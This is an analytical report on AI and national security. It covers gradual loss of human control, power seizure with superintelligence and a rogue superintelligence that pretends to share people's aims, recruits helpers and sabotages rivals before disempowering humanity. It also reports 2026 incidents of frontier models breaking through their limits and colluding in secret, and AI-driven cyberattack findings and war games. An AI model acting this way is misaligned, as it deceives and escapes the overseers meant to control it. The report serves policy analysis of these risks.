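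A hypothetical border agency shows how this could happen. At first, an AI system screens cargo and an officer approves each decision. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), a set of four scenarios from the federal government's foresight office, points out that a system that needs a person to review its output is only as fast as the reviewer. Ports elsewhere are quicker, so the agency lets officers check only the cases the system flags, and later only a sample of those. The officers who learned to inspect cargo by hand retire. After ten years, the agency cannot return to the old method without closing the port, although nobody decided to give an AI system control of the border.

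The same drift could weaken citizens' influence over their government. Governments need people to pay taxes, work and serve in the armed forces, which gives those people some bargaining power. A state that drew its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated weapons would need them less. People could still vote, but the government they elected would depend on advice that nobody could check.

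Such a state would also be easier to attack. An enemy that tampered with the cargo system would change the agency's decisions, and few people would have the skill to notice. One workshop participant feared that after "deep automatization", the "human knowledge in doing it manually will be lost". Responsibility would also be harder to trace. In one of Policy Horizons Canada's scenarios, people cannot find out who made a harmful decision, and employees often take the blame for a model's flaws.

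The concern extends beyond the Ottawa group. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Thirty-nine per cent ranked the gradual ceding of human agency to AI among the top three threats AI poses to the United States. It tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, behind deliberate misuse (72 per cent) and automated disinformation (51 per cent). The respondents' leading worry about AI in the armed forces was decision cycles too fast for human commanders.

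The drift may not run in only one direction. In Policy Horizons Canada's scenario about work, organisations adopt AI, abandon it after scandals and rehire people when it disappoints. But in a comic in the same scenario, a manager asks a laid-off employee to come back, and she declines because she has started her own business. Organisations can go back only while there are people who know the work and are willing to do it, so the danger is greatest for rare skills that take years to learn, such as running a power grid by hand.

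Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose limiting AI in certain areas, such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure, or capping the share of tasks that society automates. They argue that countries would have to agree on such limits, because a country that held back alone would fall behind. This argument is more convincing for a general cap, which would slow a country's growth, than for nuclear launch. A state loses little by keeping a person in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever its rivals do.

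### Rival superintelligences

If people can control a superintelligence, the danger comes from what they do with it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give two versions of Hypercompetition. In one, five companies each have a superintelligence: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. A chief executive and a few colleagues control each system. Governments either never tried to take over the companies or tried and failed, and the companies now influence or effectively run governments. Their rivalry might begin with cyberattacks and end with companies using the armed forces of "client governments".

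In the other version, the United States and China have each merged their companies into a national programme. Neither can be confident of defeating the other without suffering terrible damage, so the result might be a stable stand-off. According to the paper, war through miscalculation is most likely early on, before the two sides have settled into a balance.

Participants expected governments to nationalise the companies once they understood what was at stake. Those who discussed the state-run version compared it to the Cold War. They feared that the leading state might annex territory, or that a rival might strike first because it had misjudged the gap between them.

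### Seizure of power by a small group

In Hyperpower, the people who control the only superintelligence can try to make their position permanent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how this could begin in a company or a government. One project automates its own research and pulls far ahead, then uses its AI to undermine competitors. A few people in the project gain privileged control, perhaps a chief executive and close allies, or a political leader and a military faction. They use the system to disempower anyone who could remove them. If they succeed, they can also impose their values on later generations, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota call values lock-in.

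People have seized power without AI many times, but they needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order. A group with a superintelligence would need far fewer of them, because AI could plan the takeover, watch opponents and eventually operate weapons. Constitutions would also give less protection, since courts and parliaments depend on people to carry out their decisions.

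The paper expresses doubt that even well-established democracies have strong enough checks and balances, especially if the same faction commands the armed forces. It calls for safeguards inside companies, inside governments and between countries, but these aims can conflict. For example, it recommends that democratic governments take control of AI companies before the companies can build superintelligence. This would stop a chief executive from using superintelligence to capture the state, but it would also give it to a government that already has an army, which is the paper's greatest fear.

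Their boldest suggestion is to put the most powerful AI under an international body that includes rival military powers. If one member tried to seize the system, the others could threaten to retaliate. They concede that a small international faction might capture this body as well. They don't address the conflict with their assumption elsewhere that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over those who don't. An omnipotent member would have no reason to fear retaliation. The threat could deter a takeover only if seizing full control took time, or if the superintelligence had real limits.

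A takeover might not require superintelligence. Writing in August 2026 in a forum on Canada's AI strategy, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security listed four major risks: extreme concentration of power, war between great powers, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. He argued that the first three could happen before AI surpasses human intelligence. If he is right about concentration of power, governments should strengthen checks on who can command the best models without waiting for signs of superintelligence.

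The participants' views depended heavily on which country controlled the superintelligence. Those who imagined an American one saw some benefits but disagreed about their size. Some thought it might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, not ideas. They thought the main danger was nuclear war, perhaps because an adversary would attack before the gap grew too wide. They also discussed a military coup in the United States. The group that imagined a Chinese superintelligence found no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested that Canada could only hope to be on Washington's good side.

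This reassurance about American control does not fit well with Cass-Beggs and da Mota's doubts about checks in any democracy. One participant in the closing session was much closer to their view, saying that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands".

### A superintelligence that nobody controls

In the Rogue ASI scenario, less careful companies overtake careful ones, and at least one superintelligence then develops goals of its own. At first it needs people, so it pretends to share their aims, provides useful inventions and strategic advice, and recruits helpers through jobs, threats or persuasion. It also sabotages any project that might produce a competitor. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people, and it disempowers or destroys humanity. A state is harmed well before then, when its government starts to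 rely on advice from a system that is working against it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that people would probably be unable to stop such a system once it could outthink them, so they put prevention first. As a last resort, they would isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs, or shut down the internet and every computer it might have reached. Participants considered more drastic measures, including electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world, but recognised that the pulses would themselves cause mass starvation. They also suggested paper archives, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, drawing on Cold War plans for life after a nuclear war. One participant compared these measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries, because a country ready to live without its computers would cope better with many other disasters.

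### Does a five per cent chance oblige governments to prepare?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to have no plans even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were "only five percent", because the consequences could be so great. They do not say how likely any of their scenarios is.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years, that it would then have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that the disaster would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $5 trillion, or $50 billion. If preparation cut the chance of disaster only slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $45 billion, so the preparation would be worth up to $5 billion.

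The result depends as much on the two-point improvement as on the five per cent, and nobody knows how much any given measure would help. Stockpiles might make no difference against a superintelligence that people cannot stop. A crash programme to build one first might make things worse. If it raised the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 22 per cent, it would add $5 billion to the expected loss, on top of its own cost. The calculation also leaves out other uses for the money, such as preparing for a pandemic.

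The size of the loss can also make the calculation useless for setting priorities. If human extinction is counted as a large enough loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify any expense. The same would then apply to every other imaginable catastrophe, and a government could not use the calculation to choose between them. The argument therefore needs evidence that the probability is not negligible. Caution about ruin does support the argument, however. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires, because they could not recover from losing their home, and a government can reasonably do the same.

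Five per cent looks low beside the forecasts in the American survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a median forecast of 2032 for AGI, and 80 per cent of respondents expected it by 2035. The sample probably leans towards people who take AI seriously, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and their contacts. But even someone who thought these respondents far too confident could accept a five per cent chance of AGI within five years. The case is weaker for superintelligence, because the median forecast was 2038 and 20 respondents said that AGI would never lead to it.

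The practitioners agreed much less about how much risk to accept. When asked what chance of catastrophe society should tolerate for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 per cent said less than one per cent, 26 per cent said five per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to give a figure. Fifty-six people gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk by 2050, and 45 per cent of them put the risk in a higher range than their own limit. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat the acceptable level of risk as a political choice that should involve citizens, and calculating expected losses cannot settle it.

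### "No regrets" and "necessary bets"

The five-per-cent argument gives governments a good reason to have plans, which are inexpensive. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further. They divide their recommendations into "no regrets" policies, which should help in most or all futures, and "necessary bets", which would prevent the worst outcome in a particular future. Planners normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments may have to start on both at once because AI could advance suddenly. They call the costs "relatively modest".

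Many of the no-regrets policies deserve the name, including defences against cyberattack, better detection of new pathogens, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI incidents, and copies of important knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The recommendation that governments encourage widespread use of reliable AI is more doubtful. According to the same paper, reliable systems spread fastest and can displace people from decisions even when each one works as intended. A country that feared gradual disempowerment might well regret this policy.

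The bets can also conflict. Governments would prepare for a stall by removing regulations that slow adoption, but for the Precipice by agreeing on international limits to adoption. Other bets, such as the ability to enforce a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, would need years of negotiation and intrusive inspections. The bets were deliberately chosen without regard to political feasibility, on the grounds that a crisis can quickly make unthinkable measures acceptable. That is a good reason to draft an agreement in advance, but the agreement would still be hard to carry out.

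### Three assumptions behind the extreme scenarios

None of the five scenarios includes a lasting period of AGI, on the assumption that superintelligence would follow almost at once. A developer with one human-level AI could run many copies day and night, faster than people work. But the copies would share limited computing power, the bottleneck that Davidson identified. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents expected a gap of about five years between AGI and superintelligence. That is longer than many governments last, and throughout it a state would have to deal with AI that equalled its best experts but could not outthink everyone.

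Several participants doubted that a superintelligence would make its controller nearly omnipotent. They pointed to supply chains, energy and cost as limits, listed data centres as weak points, and suggested looking for "elements that are not its strength". However, a large advantage that fell short of omnipotence could still let a faction take over a country. Participants also thought that just believing a rival had superintelligence could lead to war.

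It is harder to settle whether the extreme cases deserve priority. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with Perry World House, leaves open whether the ambiguous period before AGI is the more dangerous one. Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff led two of the workshop's discussion groups, produced four scenarios without AGI or superintelligence, covering AI in everyday life, AI companions, unreliable automated decisions and disruption at work. In one invented news report, a faulty update from a single company shuts down more than a million robots. Such failures are less severe than those in the workshop's later scenarios, but governments could face them sooner and have more chance of learning from them.

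Cass-Beggs and da Mota reply that officials neglect the extreme cases, and Canada's record partly supports them. Its AI strategy of June 2026 did not discuss security or military matters, although more than 30 members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. In the August forum, however, da Mota emphasised a danger much closer to gradual disempowerment than to a rogue superintelligence. He wrote that AI's greatest security risk, and opportunity, is its potential to transform the knowledge on which a country relies, and he warned that military use of AI could erode the judgement it is supposed to support.

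### The 2030 scenarios in late 2026

Part of the Precipice arrived about four years early. In that scenario, AI agents complete software and engineering jobs that would take an expert hours or days, and the best public models were in that range by November 2026 on METR's measure. Other parts have not arrived. There are not millions of humanoid robots at work, and Hong's results suggest that AI is not yet the "drop-in" virtual worker that the workshop paper associates with AGI. Models have improved too much since the workshop for AI to have stalled then. AI could still stall at its present level, but that level is already close to the one at which the Precipice begins.

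The assumption about control has held up less well. The Precipice has "mostly high" controllability, though people might lose control of some agents in it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier models broke through their limits and acted against real computer systems. In some of them, agents colluded in secret, as the Ottawa participants had feared. Late 2026 therefore resembles a combination left out of the five futures, in which AI is capable but short of AGI and people cannot reliably control it. For a government in that position, the most useful items on the no-regrets list are incident reporting and joint emergency plans, because people can still stop these agents if they find out in time.

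## AI-enabled cyberattack: the 2026 warnings and exercises

Researchers can measure AI's hacking ability more directly than most of the dangers in the Ottawa scenarios, because they can have an AI system attack a computer and see whether it gets in. By late 2026 they knew a good deal about how AI performs against a computer that nobody is defending, but much less about what a state could achieve with it against an enemy that responds. Much of the disagreement among experts is about the second question.

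### How AI changes an attack

Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker finds one, writes code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and then usually works through the network towards something valuable. Defenders try to find the mistake first, write a correction (a patch), and install it on every affected machine.

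AI can put defenders at greater risk by speeding up attackers, even if defenders patch as quickly as before. Suppose a software company publishes a patch, which also alerts attackers to the flaw, and a hospital takes 15 days to test and install it. If a skilled attacker needs 20 days to write an exploit, the hospital will have installed the patch five days earlier, but if an AI agent needs only one day, the hospital will be exposed for 14 days.

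AI also lowers the skill an attacker needs and lets one attacker run many operations at once. If an attack works against 2 per cent of targets (an invented figure), a team with time to try ten targets has about an 18 per cent chance of breaching at least one. If AI agents let the same team try 200, the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

Defenders can use the same models, and a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of the 2026 debate, but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could repair their systems. The NSA had access, but the Cybersecurity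 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, did not.

By early June, about 50 of these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's count, cited in the blog post *The Mythos NSA Story Is Amazing*. Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, disclosing and patching them. Some machines are also hard to patch because they run old or custom-built software.

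Maschmeyer (2026), writing for the security site Lawfare, nevertheless expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because AI is good at detection and poor at deception. His argument is most convincing for operations in which an intruder has to stay hidden for months, and it applies less to a thief who needs access for only an hour.

### RAND's comparison of AI agents with people

In 2025 RAND ran an experiment to measure uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person beyond what other tools provide. Novices and people with technical training or a cybersecurity background attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to retrieve hidden text. Even with the best chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours, participants almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND found no statistically significant uplift.

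In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Anthropic models that anyone could use in April 2026. The models ran in Claude Code, a program that lets them write and run code by themselves. They solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze.

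The models were newer than those in the first experiment, and they acted for themselves instead of advising a person. Someone using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, type it in and work out why it failed, whereas an agent does all of that itself. The comparison cannot show which change mattered more, but this makes little difference to network defenders, since attackers get both newer models and agents.

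One model also found another model's progress on the same target and used it to save time and money. In a real network, an agent could similarly exploit a break-in that the victim had only partly cleaned up. Investigators might then find traces of two attackers, which would make it harder to establish who carried out the attack.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, in which nobody monitored the target machines or tried to remove the intruder. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They think such challenges are nearly too easy for models and that useful tests now need live defenders, which makes them much more expensive to run.

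Tests of stronger models have the same limitation. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the previous generation of Claude. But the network had no live defenders, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms.

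The speed at which AI models' cyber capabilities are improving is clearer than their current level. Just Security reports that frontier models scored near zero on expert challenges from the security research firm Irregular until mid-2025, and reached 60 per cent by late autumn.

### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented case of AI finding a weakness that experts had missed involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a cryptographic method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

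Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was sound.

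HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in such a grid if they could find one efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found that way. Mythos found one, which roughly halves the scheme's effective key length. Each extra bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

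The larger versions are still impractical to break, and no working system used HAWK. Its designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was efficiency. According to the lecture slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), HAWK stopped being a candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Cryptography Engineering, says Mythos achieved the result by applying known tools more carefully than anyone had before, without inventing fundamentally new mathematics. The blogger thinks this is bad news for other schemes that few people have examined closely, but that the timing is fortunate because the world is still choosing its quantum-resistant standards and can discard weak candidates.

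The same blogger was less impressed by Anthropic's second result, an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. Mythos made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster, but it works only against a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling and is still far from practical. Mythos found the attack in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to check it. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key.

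Having to check AI's work slows scientists down, but a hostile intelligence service could test an attack by trying it. Such a service could easily afford $100,000 and would have no reason to warn the designers a month in advance, as Anthropic did.

### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, before Anthropic published the HAWK attack, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would probably surpass what industry expected and fundamentally transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, they argued that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. They also warned that businesses that neglected their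 defences risked "growing operational and strategic disadvantage".

The agencies were trying to persuade company directors to spend money on security, and they gave no probability for any particular attack. "Months" refers to when models' capabilities would change, not to when a disaster would happen. On this narrower reading, the warning has held up well, since the HAWK result followed within five weeks, but "fundamentally transforming" is too vague to disprove.

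*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the urgent problem is AI making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible. It describes fears of autonomous AI attacks as understandable but misplaced, and says defenders who prepare for exotic new exploits may neglect the familiar attacks. The agencies may not disagree, because faster and cheaper attacks are a large part of what they warned about.

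The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) ran from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. Its 67 forecasters estimated the probability that a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries during that time. The threshold was low, as a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could qualify. Their final estimate was 4 per cent, and no such attack occurred.

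This is mild evidence against the most alarming predictions. The 4 per cent was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack, so it shows little foresight. An attack also counted only if a credible organisation blamed a state for it and credible reports described AI's part in it. If a state had broken into a power grid but was waiting for a war to attack it, the break-in would not have counted.

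### What the NSA told Senator Warner

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He was speaking at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), a hearing on innovation and affordability. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The four witnesses came from a technology trade association and three research organisations. Rudd was not among them, so the public has only Warner's account of what Rudd told him.

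The Economist printed the remark three days later, and social media users turned it into a story that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". Shashank Joshi, the journalist who reported it, then said he had quoted Warner accurately but that readers should not take the words literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats.

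An unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published in SecurityWeek as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together. Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that it could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment.

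Jake Williams, a specialist quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), pointed out that an attacker who knows of a flaw in a classified system must still get onto the classified network, which is very hard. Adrian Sanabria, another specialist quoted there, said he had seen considerable evidence that Mythos needs an expert to direct it before it finds significant problems, and none to the contrary.

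Sanabria's remark seems to contradict RAND's finding that people without expertise can now direct an attack, probably because the two concern different targets. A capture-the-flag challenge has a planted flaw and a flag to retrieve, so the agent knows that there is something to find and when it has succeeded. In a real organisation, an expert may still have to choose where to look and judge which findings matter. The HAWK result weakens Sanabria's point a little, because the person directing Mythos had no special knowledge of the mathematics involved.

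More than 100 security specialists and executives also questioned whether Mythos was exceptional, writing to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They had a motive to say so, because they wanted the government to lift its 12 June order that Anthropic keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But if they were right, the danger was greater than Warner suggested, because other models, which his account did not mention, could do similar things.

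The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presents Rudd's alarm as the likely reason for the order. It dates the test to 11 June, but Warner spoke of the test in the past tense that day, so it must have been over by then. Anthropic said the government had told it only about a possible narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order shows how crude a legal limit can be, because Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality and so switched both models off for everyone, including people using them to repair software.

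The public evidence therefore supports a much smaller claim than Warner's: in an authorised test, a frontier model helped find flaws in some classified American systems within hours. That is still serious, because those systems should be among the best protected in the country.

### Cyber Surprise and Red Kraken

Tests of models cannot show how governments would cope with an attack. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND study (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), advised governments to expect AI-run attacks and to keep practising with war games, while accepting that nobody knew the attacks' precise capabilities or timing. Several groups ran such games in 2026.

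In RAND's Cyber Surprise, one of its two-hour "Day After" games, China has an AI-based advantage in cyber operations. The scenario resembles Mitre's "wonder weapon" problem, but a hacking advantage is harder to observe than missiles, which a government can photograph. A government may learn of a rival's hacking advantage only from an attack or a spy, so players have to weigh a response before they can be sure how large the advantage is. Rich Girven of RAND describes the games as a way to study how policymakers reason and sometimes falter "when technology moves faster than comprehension". On that description, the games are not evidence that China has such an advantage or soon will.

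In the CSIS exercise of 21 July 2026, a bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, played the American government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played their opponent, Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding describe the exercise in CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

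In the war game, the crisis begins in the summer of 2027, when China holds a huge military exercise that in effect cuts Taiwan off. The players can't tell whether China means to frighten the island, blockade it or invade. American intelligence detects preparations to attack the ports, railways and airports that would carry American forces and supplies towards the Pacific. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the players have to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make things worse.

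Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and the information it relies on: stolen credentials, misinformation, tampered sensors, the software that plans shipments, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

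In the first move the Americans spread their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers to the government. In the final move it targeted AI-based logistics software and the data used to forecast demand and route cargo. Its aim had shifted from stopping the trucks to giving false information to the people directing them.

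A few days' delay would do little harm in peacetime but could matter greatly at the start of a war. Jensen and Harding measured the attacker's success mainly by the time China gained while the Americans restored the ports and cleared the backlog. They also noted the resemblance to Volt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government that has spent years hiding in American infrastructure, apparently to disrupt it in a crisis.

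Part of the outcome follows from the rules. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of the ten targets, an attacker who moves second can put five on each of four targets and win all four. Any defender who spreads out will lose somewhere, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The more useful finding is that the players repeatedly left commercial shipping software unprotected, even though the American armed forces rely on it and do not own it.

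Jensen and Harding say the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and they recommend that Congress test bills against such agents with the help of think tanks like CSIS. But the agent, Red Kraken, learned from past operations and published studies, including CSIS's own. Nobody can check its choices against secret Chinese plans, and a real Chinese commander might do something new. One three-move game also cannot show whether a different agent, or a human expert, would have attacked the same places.

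Reporters had to leave before the game began so that the lawmakers could speak freely. Published accounts describe what the American team did but not who disagreed. Before the game, Representative Michael McCaul told the others that China was only three to five months behind in AI. If he was right, restricting a model like Mythos to trusted users would give only brief protection.

The US Army had tried a related scenario in the spring with executives from 14 technology companies and Cyber Command. In the exercise, set during a 2027 Pacific crisis, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could keep up (Breaking Defense, 2026). This raised the question of when to let defensive AI act without human approval, since a system that cuts off suspicious computers at machine speed could also cut off the Army's own. Brandon Pugh, the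 Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

### European officials and a national AI champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe, the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded a frontier model called FlowGPT. Criminals were now using the model for large-scale cyberattacks, whereas the enemy in Red Kraken was a foreign state.

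The officials in the exercise spent much of the discussion debating whether they faced a national emergency or a matter for the police, when they needed to respond. A steady rise in attacks has no obvious point at which it becomes an emergency. Nobody had assessed how exposed the country's hospitals, power companies and ministries were, so the officials also could not tell which needed help first.

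The government's stake in FlowGPT made it harder for ministers to act. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company they had promoted as a national asset. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. This was a practical example of Mitre's general worry that governments do not build the technology they have to control.

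In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Ministers could press FlowGPT's developer to block criminals or change the model, but no company could recall the new one. That left them with measures to protect the victims, and the proposals conflicted. Some would have restricted access to the AI model, while others would have simulated attacks on critical systems to find their weak points, which requires access to capable AI. The officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing would help more victims protect themselves, but it could also show hostile states what the government knew.

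Most of the priorities that emerged were preparations to make before a crisis, such as agreeing on thresholds for declaring one, reviewing cyber defences and lining up independent experts who can test models. Officials found it more useful to give specific advice to the organisations most at risk than to issue broad public warnings or say nothing. They also saw public funding as leverage, since a government that pays for a model can demand information about it.

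The organisers wrote some of these lessons into the scenario. In it, the government could not evaluate FlowGPT, so players predictably wanted to be able to. One of the organisers is also a government body that evaluates models. The confusion over thresholds is better evidence because it came from the officials' own behaviour. It arose in all three countries, but all three sessions used the same script, which may explain some of the agreement.

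### Why cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects

The exercises assume that a cyberattack could influence the course of a war or paralyse a government. Experts have predicted this for decades, but it has rarely happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper from July 2026 (Sulmeyer, 2026), gives three reasons why states have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, for limited and local purposes.

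Attackers find it harder to predict the effects of a cyberattack than the damage from a bomb. Someone who disables a power company's software may not know whether engineers will restore supply in an hour or a month, or whether the damage will spread to a friendly country. Governments also classify their cyber capabilities so heavily that planners may have trouble combining them with the rest of a campaign. Sophisticated attacks need experts, and even large states have too few to attack many difficult targets at once.

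Sulmeyer argues that AI's main effect will be to relieve the shortage of experts, and that this shortage has been the main obstacle to strategic effects. RAND's comparison and the HAWK attack support the first claim, because in each case a model did work that would previously have required specialists. Copies of a model are much easier to obtain than specialists, so an agency that could once run ten demanding operations at a time might run hundreds.

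It is less certain that the shortage of experts was the most important limit. Having a hundred attacks ready makes it more likely that some will work, but a commander still won't know whether any one of them will keep a port closed for three days. AI might also help predict an attack's effects, for example by simulating the target network, but only if the attacker has accurate information about that network. AI helps least with secrecy, which depends on rules that a government can change with or without AI.

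Some cyber operations depend less on predicting what an attack will break. Just Security gives the 2015 theft of millions of American security clearance files as an example of a cyber operation with strategic impact. Chinese intelligence officers spent months inside government networks collecting the files, and they did not need such predictions because they were not trying to damage anything. If AI relieves the shortage of experts before it improves prediction, espionage on that scale may become common sooner than the coordinated shutdowns that exercises tend to depict.

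## AI and biological weapons: RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

Researchers cannot test AI's contribution to biological weapons as directly as its hacking ability, because they cannot have someone make a weapon. Instead, they test people and models on parts of the work or on harmless substitutes. Experts disagree about how much researchers can infer about a real attack from these tests. The same uncertainty was present throughout RAND's exercise on the subject.

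### A pandemic that begins with an accident

Viral Uplift is another of RAND's "Day After" games. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to obtain similar weapons. The players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group, and recommend how the American government should respond.

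*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games involving 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts, with about 12 in each game. The players' recommendations consistently depended on how they answered a few questions: whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors, what would justify escalation, what would deter an enemy, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

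Among the capabilities they proposed, they ranked biological surveillance and early warning first. This means looking for signs of an outbreak before it becomes obvious, for example by testing hospital patients or wastewater. Their other proposals included closer monitoring of the weapons' spread and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

There is a good case for that ranking, because early warning also works against natural diseases and so is close to a no-regret action. If cases double every three days, a government that notices an outbreak 15 days sooner faces one thirty-second as many cases. But some outbreaks would be much harder to notice. In a study of how to protect the United States against severe biological threats, RAND (2025) separated a "fast" scenario, in which a lethal disease outpaces countermeasures, from a "silent" one, in which the disease is hard to detect. Surveillance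 that relies on people falling ill would help least in the silent scenario.

The scenario also made this answer more likely, because players who start with a pandemic already under way will naturally wish they had heard about it earlier. Players in a game about a foiled plot might have put intelligence first. The scenario also assumes that AI can help create such a virus.

### From an intention to an attack

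A would-be attacker has to choose a biological agent, obtain or make it, produce enough of it in a usable form, and release it. Throughout, the attacker must avoid detection and, usually, infection. An attempt can fail at any of these stages.

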